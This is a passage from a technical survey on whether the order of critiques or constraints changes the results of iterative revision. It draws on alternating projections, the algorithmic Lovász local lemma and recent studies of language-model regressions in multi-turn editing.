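The two orders end at different points, but both points satisfy both constraints. Neither order makes the smallest change that satisfies both, even though each projection is the smallest change that satisfies its own constraint. The nearest point that satisfies both is (0, 0), at a distance of 2.24 from the start, while the two orders end at distances of 2.55 and 2.50.

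A constraint is *convex* if, whenever two points satisfy it, every point on the straight line between them does too. When convex constraints can all be satisfied at once, repeatedly projecting onto each in turn leads to a point that satisfies them all. *Infeasibility and error bound imply finite convergence of alternating projections* (2020) describes this method and an alternative due to Cimmino, which projects the current point onto every constraint separately and moves to the average of the results. The order of the constraints doesn't affect the average. From (2, 1), Cimmino's method approaches (−0.0625, 0.0625), which is 2.27 from the start, closer than the result of either sequence in the table.

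If only one point satisfies all the constraints, every successful order must lead to it. For example, if the constraints are x = 0 and x + y = 0, both orders converge to (0, 0). Order can change the solution only when more than one point satisfies the constraints, and many different revisions can usually satisfy a set of critiques of prose.

When the demands are incompatible, order matters more. Suppose one critic wants x = 0 and another wants x = 1. A reviser who satisfies them in turn moves between 0 and 1 until the loop stops, and the result is whatever the last critic asked for. Averaging the two demands gives 0.5 from any starting value.

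The reviser could also go only part of the way towards each demand. If each revision covers half the distance, the drafts eventually cycle between 1/3 and 2/3. If each covers a tenth, they cycle between about 0.47 and 0.53, so smaller steps weaken the last critic's influence. De Pierro conjectured that such cycles always approach a least-squares compromise as the steps shrink, but *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* (2018) shows that this can fail.

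With two incompatible constraints, full projections end in a cycle between two points as close together as the constraints allow. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti proved in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* (2011) that with three or more constraints, no single function has these cycles as its minimisers for every choice of constraints. So taking turns may not minimise the overall dissatisfaction of three critics with conflicting demands, however it is measured.

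### Repairing constraints in any order

One can often describe a draft as a set of choices, such as which warnings to include. Suppose that someone makes every choice at random, that each constraint then fails with probability at most p, and that each constraint shares choices with at most d others. The *Lovász local lemma* guarantees that some combination of choices satisfies every constraint if epd ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718.

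The total number of constraints doesn't matter. Harris, Iliopoulos and Kolmogorov (2020) illustrate this with logical formulas in *A new notion of commutativity for the algorithmic Lovász Local Lemma*. If each constraint depends on ten yes-or-no choices and fails for only one of their 1,024 combinations, each choice can appear in up to 37 constraints.

The lemma shows that a solution exists without finding it. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, gave a simple way to find one when the choices are independent:

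1. Make every choice at random.
2. If any constraints fail, pick one of them and redraw all the choices it depends on.
3. Repeat step 2 until no constraint fails.

The algorithm can pick the failing constraint in any way at all. To bound the number of repairs, Moser and Tardos assign each constraint A a number x(A) between 0 and 1 such that

Pr[A fails] ≤ x(A) · ∏ (1 − x(B))

where the product runs over every other constraint B that shares a choice with A. The algorithm then repairs A at most x(A)/(1 − x(A)) times on average. In the example with ten choices per constraint, each constraint shares choices with at most 360 others, and x = 1/361 meets the condition. Each constraint therefore needs at most 1/360 of a repair on average. Even with 3,600 constraints, the expected total is at most ten.

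The proof shows why the bound holds for any order of repairs. For every repair, Moser and Tardos build a tree of earlier repairs that could have made it necessary. Whichever rule picks the next repair, the probability that a particular tree occurs is at most the product of the failure probabilities of the constraints in it. Adding these products over all possible trees gives the bound.

However, the theorem does not determine which solution the algorithm finds. Guo, Jerrum and Liu (2016) point out in *Uniform Sampling through the Lovász Local Lemma* that the algorithm can favour some solutions over others, and a small example shows that the order of repairs can change which solutions it favours.

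Suppose a medicine leaflet has three optional sentences warning about drowsiness: one for drivers, one for machine operators and a general one. Drivers must receive a warning, from either their own sentence or the general one, and so must operators. The first draft has none of these sentences, so both requirements fail. To repair a requirement, a program tosses a coin for each of the two sentences that could satisfy it, and includes the sentence if the coin lands heads. When both requirements fail, a fixed rule decides which one the program repairs first.

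| Warnings in the final leaflet | Drivers first | Operators first |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 33% | 33% |
| General and drivers | 44% | 0% |
| General and operators | 0% | 44% |
| Drivers and operators | 11% | 11% |
| All three | 11% | 11% |

Both orders succeed with probability 1 and need about 1.8 repairs on average. But the leaflet never ends up with just the general warning and the warning for whichever group, drivers or operators, comes second.

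Order can therefore affect which solution the model reaches without affecting whether it succeeds. A tester who checked only the two requirements would miss this effect.

According to Guo and colleagues, the bias disappears if constraints that share a choice never fail together. Suppose the leaflet no longer has to warn drivers, but must not contain both the general warning and the drivers' one, because that would be repetitive. This new constraint can fail only when the general warning is present, and the operators' requirement can fail only when it is absent, so the program never has to decide between them.

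Jerrum proves a stronger result under the same condition. If the random values that each choice will take on successive redraws are fixed in advance, every order makes the same repairs in total and ends at the same solution. The proof uses a version of Newman's lemma. Constraints that fail at the same time share no choices, so the algorithm can repair them in either order and reach the same state. For a wider class of problems, Jerrum's method still samples solutions without bias, but only if a fixed rule picks each repair from the current set of failures.

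### Commuting repairs that involve chance

Moser and Tardos assume that the program can redraw one choice without affecting the rest. This isn't true of a running order for speakers, where moving one speaker to a new slot displaces another. Earlier researchers had extended the method to many problems of this kind, but their general methods needed a specific rule for picking the next repair.

Kolmogorov (2015), in *Commutativity in the Algorithmic Lovász Local Lemma*, showed when that rule is unnecessary. Repairs are commutative if, whenever the search can fix two unrelated flaws in one order, it can also fix them in the opposite order and reach the same state. Each original route must have its own reversed route. In the strongest version, both routes must also have the same probability. Under this version and a condition like that of the local lemma, any rule for choosing repairs works. Kolmogorov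 adds that the rule may still affect the number of steps in practice.

Harris and colleagues give a simpler and more general definition. For each flaw f, they write a matrix A_f whose entries are the probabilities that repairing f turns one state into another. Repairs of two unrelated flaws f and g commute if

A_f A_g = A_g A_f

The left side gives the probability of every result when the search repairs f first, and the right side when it repairs g first. Individual runs can differ, but the two orders must give the same distribution of results. This condition suits a language model better than the equation for fixed edits. For a reviser that sees no history, each entry of the matrix for critique f is the probability that the policy π turns the current draft into a particular next draft in response to f. If the matrices for two critiques commute, their order does not affect the distribution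 of results, however much individual runs vary.

Harris and colleagues also show how commutativity limits bias in the final solution. In their example, the search must pick one cell from each row and column of an n × n grid of coloured cells so that all the picked colours differ. If each colour appears at most 27n/256 times, the search picks any given cell with a probability between 0.53/n and 1.36/n. Choosing uniformly among all ways to pick one cell per row and column, ignoring colour, would give each cell a probability of 1/n. So with these commuting repairs, no cell is more than about 2.6 times as likely to be picked as another.

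### What a language model reviser can manage

These results assume that a repair leaves unrelated parts of the solution alone, but language models often change more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python programs, so that they knew the smallest correct repair. In one case, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the unnecessary changes in working repairs averaged 0.195, or roughly a fifth of the function's length.

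Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their excess editing to 0.131 and raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made more than four times as many unnecessary changes as Claude Opus 4.7. Training a model with reinforcement learning to make small edits reduced its excess to 0.050. These experiments did not compare orders of critiques, but two repairs that each rewrite a fifth of a function unnecessarily are more likely to overlap than two one-line repairs.

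Undoing an edit is unreliable too. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to transform documents and then reverse the change, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the exception, and most models preserved it almost perfectly. Basic tools for reading, writing and running files did not help the four models tested with them. The transformations were larger than the edits most critiques require, and newer models may do better.

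More restrictive editing tools may work better. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that lets a model edit a scientific paper by replacing one block of up to 40 lines at a time. A program rejects the edit if the paper no longer compiles or contains a citation or number missing from the records. Yang gave 192 short papers, each with one fault to fix, to the model qwen3.7-plus. An unrelated sentence about the number of layers in a network survived in 94.4% of the accepted edits.

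Yang also reports a much larger contrast, in which the sentence survived all 192 line edits and none of the 192 section rewrites. But a script made these changes and was written to alter the sentence in every rewrite, so the contrast does not measure how models behave. When a live model made the edits, a quarter failed because it tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format does not allow. After such a failure, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section, which again risks changing text that should stay the same.

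Two other designs give the model less chance to alter text by accident. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) has the model copy unchanged lines by giving their line numbers instead of retyping them. In *Editing as Language* (2026), an agent edits the contents of its own prompt, but no edit can change a locked block, and the system ignores most malformed edits. The system still applies edits in the order the model writes them, so a strict format alone does not guarantee that order makes no difference.

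Structured operations such as Pulo's do the most to make order irrelevant, because a program carries out each change and can guarantee what it affects. In a small test, language models renamed a method across eight files more reliably with these operations than with text editing, and used far fewer tokens. The test involved a single rename, so it did not show whether models can combine several operations in any order. Such operations also suit code better than prose, because no program can carry out an instruction like "make the argument clearer".

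Dividing a prose draft into sections can turn one shared constraint into several separate ones. In the medicine notice, locking the caveat once the reviser has added it helps only if the caveat comes before the cut. If the cut comes first, the notice still ends at 115 words. But suppose the designer gives the caveat its own 15-word section and limits the main text to 85 words. The critiques become "write the caveat section" and "cut the main text to 85 words". A reviser that edits only the named section then produces a 100-word notice that includes the caveat, in either order. If the reviser also sees only that section, the order cannot affect the wording either. Critiques about tone or consistency are harder to divide because they apply to every section.

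## Addressing critiques one at a time or together

When critiques can't be confined to separate sections, a revision loop must either address them one at a time or all at once. This resembles choosing between projecting onto each constraint in turn and averaging the projections, except that a language model's revisions can also violate requirements that no critique mentions.

No known experiment has had a recent model apply the same list of critiques to the same draft in many different orders, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from an early comparison of revision schedules and a study that reordered the constraints in a request. The main reason to expect order to matter is that a revision can break something that was already right, and several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens.

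### Revising after each critic or after all of them

Nathani and colleagues also compared their usual mixture of eager and lazy critics with an all-eager version, which revises the draft after each critic, and an all-lazy version, which revises it once after all of them. The mixture settles variable names early to avoid conflicts over them.

The test used 100 school mathematics problems, each with an irrelevant fact added. Two OpenAI models solved them in 2023 by writing short programs.

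| Schedule | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 73% | 71% |
| All lazy | 69% | 66% |
| All eager | 73% | 66% |
| Mixed | 78% | 67% |

With 100 problems and accuracy near 75%, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. If the runs were independent, the 9-point gap between the mixed and lazy schedules for ChatGPT would be about 1.5 standard errors of the difference, which is weak evidence. All the schedules used the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could be more precise. For GPT-3.5, the three schedules were within a point of each other, and all three did worse than leaving the solution alone. Nathani and colleagues noticed that this model often reported errors in correct solutions.

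Another version of the experiment stopped revising a solution once its answer was right, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance. ChatGPT then scored 80% with the lazy schedule, 80% with eager and 81% with mixed. This suggests that the schedules differed mainly in how many correct solutions they made wrong, and less in how many wrong ones they corrected. The comparison is rough because these runs allowed four rounds and the ordinary ones used two.

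An eager round can include five revisions and a lazy round only one. Later critics in an eager round also read a draft that earlier revisions have changed, so the critiques themselves differ. Because of these differences, even a large gap between the two schedules would not measure an order effect. Nathani and colleagues did not try the eager critics in another order. When they removed the variable-name critic from the mixed schedule, accuracy stayed at 79%, so the conflict that motivated the schedule had no measurable effect on this test. Removing the critic of redundant steps lowered accuracy to 70%.

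Nathani and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance because they ran into a problem that affects any schedule for addressing critiques. Many loops stop when the critic finds no more errors, but this rule is unreliable with several critics. The critic that checks for missing steps may find none in one round, and a revision for a different critic may then delete a step.

### Seven constraints in different orders

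Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, reordered constraints instead of critiques. Each of their prompts combines a task with seven constraints on features such as length, language, punctuation or format. They measured the difficulty of each type of constraint by how often a model failed to satisfy it. To describe an order with one number, they compared it with the order that runs from hardest to easiest. If C pairs of constraints appear in the same relative order in both lists, and D pairs appear in the opposite order, the index for n constraints is

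(C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The index is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Suppose a prompt has a hard constraint on length, a moderate one on capital letters and an easy one on content. If the prompt lists content first, then length, then capitals, one of the three pairs is in hardest-to-easiest order (length before capitals) and the other two are reversed, so the index is −1/3.

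Zeng and colleagues combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints, each in twelve orders, to make 24,000 prompts, and tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on two versions of each prompt. In the single-message version, the model receives the task and all the constraints together. In the turn-by-turn version, the model first answers the task alone, the user then adds one constraint per turn, and only the final response is scored. The turn-by-turn version comes close to testing for an order effect, because each new constraint is in practice a request to revise the previous response, and the same requests arrive in different orders.

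Most of the models did better with the hardest constraints first. In a single message, the share of constraints that Llama 3 8B satisfied rose from 53% in the easiest-first order to 61% in the hardest-first order. The gap was wider turn by turn, at roughly 10 points for most models and about 25 for the two Llama 3 models. The results for Llama 3 8B by type of constraint suggest why:

| Type of constraint | Single message, hardest first | Single message, easiest first | Turn by turn, easiest first |
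|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30.0% | 27.5% | 62.6% |
| Language | 67.1% | 28.2% | 64.0% |
| Punctuation | 53.1% | 23.3% | 54.2% |
| Format | 78.0% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Opening or ending | 57.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% |
| Content | 74.6% | 81.2% | 16.6% |

In the easiest-first order, content and format constraints tend to come early and length constraints tend to come late. Giving each constraint its own turn raised compliance with the length constraints from 27.5% to 62.6% but lowered compliance with the content constraints from 81.2% to 16.6%. The model followed the most recent requests and lost much of what it had done for the earlier ones.

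For every model except Mistral 7B, adding constraints one at a time over several turns worked worse than giving them all in one message when the easy constraints came first, and better when the hard ones came first.

The benefit of putting the hardest constraints first may come from putting durable requirements before fragile ones, rather than from difficulty itself. A response in the required language will usually stay in that language through later edits, but almost any edit changes its length. In the turn-by-turn version, length was the only type of constraint on which Llama 3 8B did worse as the order moved towards hardest first. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it ordered the constraints only by difficulty.

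The task was also near the limit of what these models could do. When Llama 3 8B received all seven constraints in a single message, it satisfied all of them in only 3.5% of cases, even with the best order. Recent models may be much less sensitive to order. The constraints were also generic demands rather than critiques of faults in a particular draft.

### A list without an order

When a reviser receives all the critiques together, their order can still influence it. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove that influence, called set-based prompting.

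A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, builds its representation of each word from a weighted sum over the words visible to it. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so order matters only through a code that marks each word's position and a mask that hides later words from earlier ones. Set-based prompting changes both. Suppose a prompt has a 50-word introduction, then a 10-word critique and a 20-word critique. Both critiques start at position 51, and the mask hides each from the other. Both are visible to the text after them, which starts at position 71. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that swapping the critiques then leaves the output of the computation unchanged.

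The method works on already trained models, although it presents text in a form they did not see during training. In tests on multiple-choice questions, accuracy usually stayed within the range that an unmodified model shows when the options are reordered. A developer needs control over the mask and the position codes, which commercial services generally don't offer. The mask also prevents the model from using one critique to interpret another until it reaches the text that follows them, which could matter when one critique refers to another, as in "make the same change in the summary".

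Set-based prompting guarantees order independence only within a single revision. If a reviser receives "add the missing caveat" and "cut to 100 words" together, their order in the list has no effect on the new notice. If the reviser handles one critique per round, there is no list to make order-free, but the first critique still determines which draft the second revision starts from. Changing how the model reads a list cannot prevent this, because even a prompt that listed all past critiques as an unordered set would include a draft shaped by whichever critique came first.

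*CriticGEC* (2026) describes a system for correcting Chinese grammar that uses voting so that the order of critiques can't affect the result. The system samples several critiques of the same sentence independently, and a reviser uses each one to produce a separate correction. A program then breaks every correction down into insertions, deletions and replacements of characters, and applies only the edits that appear in more than half of the corrections. But the method depends on the critiques addressing the same faults. If each of five critiques addressed a different fault, no edit would win a majority and the sentence would stay as it was.

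### How a later revision undoes an earlier one

A *regression* occurs when a revision breaks a requirement that an earlier draft satisfied. Suppose a reviser always carries out the latest critique, but each revision has a 10% chance of undoing any given earlier fix, independently of the others, and undone fixes are never restored. After five rounds with one critique each, the fifth fix is in place, but the first has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of having survived the four later revisions. On average, 82% of the fixes remain, but all five survive only 35% of the time.

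In this example, changing the order affects which fixes are most at risk but not how many survive on average. Order affects the overall success rate when some fixes are more likely than others to undo earlier ones. In the medicine notice, adding the caveat last always breaks the word limit, while cutting last removes the caveat only some of the time, so the caveat should be added first.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on regressions in recent models. It measures whether a model can solve a task within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure, and compares this with K independent attempts. The study tested 16 models on seven benchmarks covering programming, following instructions, specialist knowledge, medical advice and research. The feedback often covers several faults in one message, and the prompt normally includes every earlier attempt.

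The gains models made from feedback were largely unrelated to the gains they made from independent attempts, with a correlation of −0.08 across 26 combinations of model and benchmark. On CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7% of tasks in five independent attempts and 50% in five attempts with feedback. Feedback narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 33 points to 7 on one set of instruction-following tasks, but widened it from 11 points to 52 on one set of programming tasks.

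Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 list the changes that the feedback requested and judge whether the next attempt made them. Of 842 revisions, 186 (22%) satisfied none of the requests, 289 (34%) satisfied at least one fully or in part but not all, and 367 (44%) satisfied all. Many in the last group still failed, because the revision broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was common in the specialist-knowledge and instruction-following tasks, which have many separate requirements, and less common in programming.

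A model assigned the labels. Yen and colleagues did not tell it which model had written an attempt or whether the attempt had passed, and they required it to support each judgement with an exact quotation. A second model, Claude Sonnet, labelled 165 of the revisions independently and chose the same category for 80% of them. Agreement was lowest for the specialist-knowledge tasks, where regressions were common.

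In one task, the model had to review material for a podcast under 18 numbered requirements. Requirement 4 is to flag damaging generalisations about groups, 11 is to refrain from rewriting content that raises serious ethical concerns, and 16 is to label every issue on a three-level scale. Three models failed these requirements on successive attempts:

| Attempt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.6 Max |
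|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 | 11, 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 | 8 | 2, 11, 13 |
| 3 | 4, 16 | 9 | None |
| 4 | 4 | None | |
| 5 | 11 | | |

GPT-5.2 reduced its failures from four to one but never passed. Its last revision proposed replacement text for the generalisations, which broke the rule against rewriting such content. Qwen3.6 Max corrected its labels but broke three other requirements, then fixed all three in one revision. The table doesn't rank the models, because Yen and colleagues picked this task as an illustration and the models had different critics and graders. Jiang and colleagues found a related pattern in their tests with exact feedback, where failed revision loops often returned to texts they had already produced.

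Even if a revision is unlikely to break any given requirement, it can have a substantial chance of breaking at least one. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, when the critic could see the grading rubric, five models repaired 73.8% of the requirements that their first attempt had failed and broke 2.1% of those it had met. If a draft meets 17 requirements and each has an independent 2.1% chance of breaking, about 30% of revisions will break at least one. The measured rates come from the best later attempt at each task, so a typical revision probably breaks more. When the critic could not see the rubric, the models repaired only 36.8% of the failed requirements, about the same as in independent attempts.

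At the other extreme, some models resubmitted the same program after a failure. Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its revisions on two programming benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. When a reviser returns a draft unchanged, the critique has no effect on the draft that the next critique is applied to. A weak reviser could show little order effect because it leaves much of the feedback unaddressed.

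Yen and colleagues also tested replacing the earlier attempts in the prompt with a summary. Compared with keeping every attempt, this lowered success by 14.4 percentage points on medical questions, 7.2 on research tasks and 6.1 on specialist-knowledge tasks. It made little difference to instruction following (−0.5 points) or to the two programming benchmarks (+1.8 and +0.5). The researchers did not examine the cause, but a summary might lose the exact wording that had satisfied a requirement, which would matter less for a program that can be tested as a whole. The figures for medical and specialist-knowledge tasks come from only two models each.

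### Reports, programs and web pages

Regressions are more frequent in long documents. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In the main test, a simulated user read the report and asked for one point it lacked. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but 31% of the points the reports already covered scored lower after the revision, because they were missing or covered less completely.

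Requests about format, such as adding bullet points, should not affect the content, yet they reduced the coverage of 21% of points. When the user asked the agent only to reflect on the report and revise it, coverage fell for about 13% of points. Chen and colleagues suggest that specific requests lead to more aggressive edits. Since a model did the scoring, some of the apparent losses may reflect inconsistent judgements of similar text.

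Chen and colleagues then continued for up to four drafts, with one new request each time. The agents still carried out about 90% of the latest requests, but they lost earlier fixes even though the old requests remained in the prompt. For Perplexity's agent, the share of all requests so far that the report satisfied fell from 90% in the second draft to 66% in the fourth. Under the simple model above, if each request succeeds 90% of the time at first, this drop implies that each later revision undid about 30% of the earlier fixes, close to the 34% of covered points that the same agent damaged in the main test.

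Instructing a separate model to edit the existing report cut the break rate from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent and from 25.6% to 9.5% for an open agent called DR Tulu. Turning the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan also helped, but less. With either method, the citations in reports by OpenAI's agent still became less reliable. The agents used fairly small models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, and stronger models may preserve more.

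Tests can detect regressions in code without a model as judge. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 short Python tasks and followed each with seven requests. The requests always came in the same order, starting with input validation, support for more types of input, and caching. After each turn, the researchers reran the tests for the original task.

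Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. The average share of tests passed fell from 87.6% to 75.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 76.1% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Annotators examined 384 failures and attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21.1% to the model forgetting a requirement. New validation code often rejected inputs that the original task allowed.

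For five of the six models, the largest loss came with the request for validation or the request for more types of input. These two requests can conflict, because strict validation may reject the strings of digits that the program must later accept. A model that added support for strings first might write better validation afterwards. But the requests always came in the same order, so the results don't show how much of a loss was due to the request and how much to its position.

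Reminding the model of all earlier requirements before each turn helped only a little, which fits the finding that forgetting was not the main problem. It raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 80.1% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 31.6% to 35.8%. Running the original tests after each turn worked better, raising the scores to 87.9% and 47.3%. If the program did worse than before, the model received the last version that had worked and tried the latest request again. Part of DeepSeek-V3's gain from this check was luck, because its first programs happened to score 3.5 points higher in that run. The check also used the same tests as the final score, and those tests mostly don't cover the new features, so a retry that left out the latest request could often pass.

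Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-Web2Code*, tested how much of this problem comes from the state of the draft. They removed regions from finished web pages or introduced small defects, then had 13 coding agents restore each page over five turns. When the agents fixed small defects, most scored above 95 out of 100 for preserving the rest of the page. When they rebuilt a whole region, the best preservation score was 65.7, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones because they changed the whole page's layout.

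Using one model, Kimi-K2.6, Li and colleagues compared ordinary editing, where each turn starts from the model's previous page, with a version where each turn starts from a correct page. Quality fell substantially across turns in ordinary editing but held up when each turn started from a correct page. Since the turns were of similar difficulty, the gap comes from errors carried forward from earlier pages. Part of the gap is due to the scoring method, because a fifth of the score depends on how closely the rest of the page matches the original, so an early mistake lowers the score in every later turn.

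This is clear evidence that the next draft depends on the condition of the current one, which is necessary for an order effect when the loop keeps no history. It doesn't show that a different order would have produced a different final page, since the repairs always came in the same sequence. These pages would suit a test of different orders well, because a perfect editor would restore the original page in any order.

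### How many critiques to give at once

If every revision risks breaking something, fewer revisions should mean less damage. Chen and colleagues have the most relevant evidence. On 75 research questions, they varied the number of missing points that the user raised in a single message. As the number grew, the agents still carried out most of the requests, and the final reports covered more. The break rate also fell, meaning that the agents damaged less of the existing report.

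The experiment compared one revision for several requests with one revision for a single request. It didn't test making the same several requests one at a time. But that would take several rewrites, each of which could do damage, and in the four-draft experiment agents did lose earlier fixes along the way. Together, the two results favour giving these agents compatible requests in one message. However, the simulated users never contradicted themselves, and real critics often disagree.

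Larger bundles can also reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) revised prompts for algebra problems using feedback on batches of examples. When each revision used all the available examples, accuracy peaked at 50 examples and then fell, although the text still fitted in the model's context window. Batches of ten drawn from 350 examples beat that peak by just over 1%.

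Very small batches made the prompt unstable. With five examples per revision, accuracy on the validation problems was more than 20% higher at step 56 than at step 24, so the result depended heavily on when the loop stopped. Larger batches gave smoother progress, but their feedback was longer and could change the prompt in contradictory ways from one revision to the next. Ding and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, each with a different order of examples. They did not repeat any order, so the differences between seeds combine the effect of order with ordinary run-to-run variation.

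## How earlier drafts and dialogue shape later revisions

An early revision can influence later ones through the draft it produces and through the earlier dialogue still visible to the reviser. For example, when the assistant first wrote the postmortem memo for a board meeting, its strategic phrases stayed in the memo and its first answer stayed in the prompt. Either could explain why the next version reads like a board paper.

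Deleting the old dialogue won't fix a problem in the memo, and rewriting the memo may not help if the reviser keeps copying from the old dialogue.

### Separating the draft from the dialogue

Long dialogues and hard-to-fix drafts normally occur together, because a loop reaches its eighth round when its drafts keep failing. Comparing long loops with short ones therefore mixes the effects of the two. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for history dependence with two otherwise identical loops, one of which has its earlier dialogue deleted.

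Suppose that two orders of critiques, A and B, lead to different drafts. With the full dialogue in view, the next revision succeeds 50% of the time after order A and 62% after order B. Without the dialogue, the rates are 65% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 5, so 5 points come from the drafts and 7 from the dialogue. If S(y, h) is the success rate from draft y with history h, and ∅ is an empty history, then

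S(y_A, h_A) − S(y_B, h_B) = [S(y_A, ∅) − S(y_B, ∅)] + [S(y_A, h_A) − S(y_A, ∅)] − [S(y_B, h_B) − S(y_B, ∅)]

The first bracket compares the two drafts without dialogue. Each of the other brackets holds a draft fixed and measures the effect of its dialogue. Most studies of long conversations report only the left side.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, is the best-known of these studies. The researchers split instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries, into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the model received all the pieces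 as a list in one message, it kept 95% of its original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only about 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, which they attribute to small early differences that grow over the conversation. Chance alone can therefore lead the same conversation to different results, which is path dependence without any deliberate change of order.

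In another version, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated every requirement and asked for a new attempt. Scores improved but stayed below those for a single complete message, so missing information can't explain the whole drop in scores. But the failed answers were both the text to improve and part of the dialogue, and the experiment doesn't show which of these roles lowered the scores.

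Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misjudge what the user wants but can still do the task. Training results support the claim that models keep this ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request revealed gradually as they would if they received it all at once. The trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance without a stronger model as teacher.

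Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, tested a setting closer to revision, where the user first states a problem with some wrong values and then corrects them turn by turn. They chose problems that the model usually solved when given all the correct information, and used GPT-4o to classify the causes of wrong final answers. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the wrong answers to earlier responses and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn.

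They also found that the final answer resembled the previous one about as closely in conversations that ended well as in those that ended badly. They call this contextual inertia, a tendency to keep old reasoning whether it was good or bad. A good reviser also keeps most of a sound answer, but these models failed by keeping about as much of a bad one.

### An ambiguous request before its clarification

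In these conversations the model learns more with each turn, but the researchers did not compare different orders of the same information, as Lin and colleagues did with ambiguous requests and their clarifications. Their main set has 290 generated tasks, and they also tested a version where the request was complete from the start:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
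| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguity first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did best with the complete request and worst when the ambiguity came first. Lin and colleagues think the model settles on one reading and then treats the clarification as an addition to it. To test this, they had a judge model score each final answer for "contamination", meaning traces of the reading the user had ruled out.

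When the ambiguity came first, average contamination was 0.125 in writing, 0.141 in planning and 0.256 in coding. A wrong guess about a program can determine its data structures and the inputs its functions accept, which are harder to change than the tone of a paragraph. In a related test of coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but changed their answer to match it in only 86.4%. Coding also had the lowest success rate with the ambiguity first, at 24.4% compared with 69.3% for writing. That gap is weaker evidence, because the coding tasks may have been harder in any order.

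If a leftover interpretation causes the failures, telling the model to abandon it should help. In the rollback test, the model was told to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. But there were only 200 supplementary trials in total, and even if all of them had been used for this comparison, the 10-point gain would have a standard error of about 6 points.

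Summarising the dialogue raised success from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled, so a summary can pass on an early guess as a fact. It can also lose details, which may be why Yen and colleagues found that summaries lowered success on tasks with many requirements.

Recency could explain part of the order effect that Lin and colleagues found, but a model that just gave more weight to the latest message should do well when the clarification comes last, and these models did worse in that order. The experiment tested only two Gemini models, one of which was also the judge, so it gives limited support for a general claim. It also does not separate the effect of the old draft from that of the old dialogue, and neither does the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

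### Loops that return to old drafts

Jiang and colleagues do separate them, in a setting where the task is clear from the start and a program reports every remaining fault. Besides the exact-length tasks, their 19 models attempted two other families of constraints. The lexical tasks require certain words, sometimes in fixed positions or at the ends of sentences. The compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence. Each family has 480 cases, and the table gives success after at most eight revisions for seven of the models:

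| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 10.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% | 33.2% |
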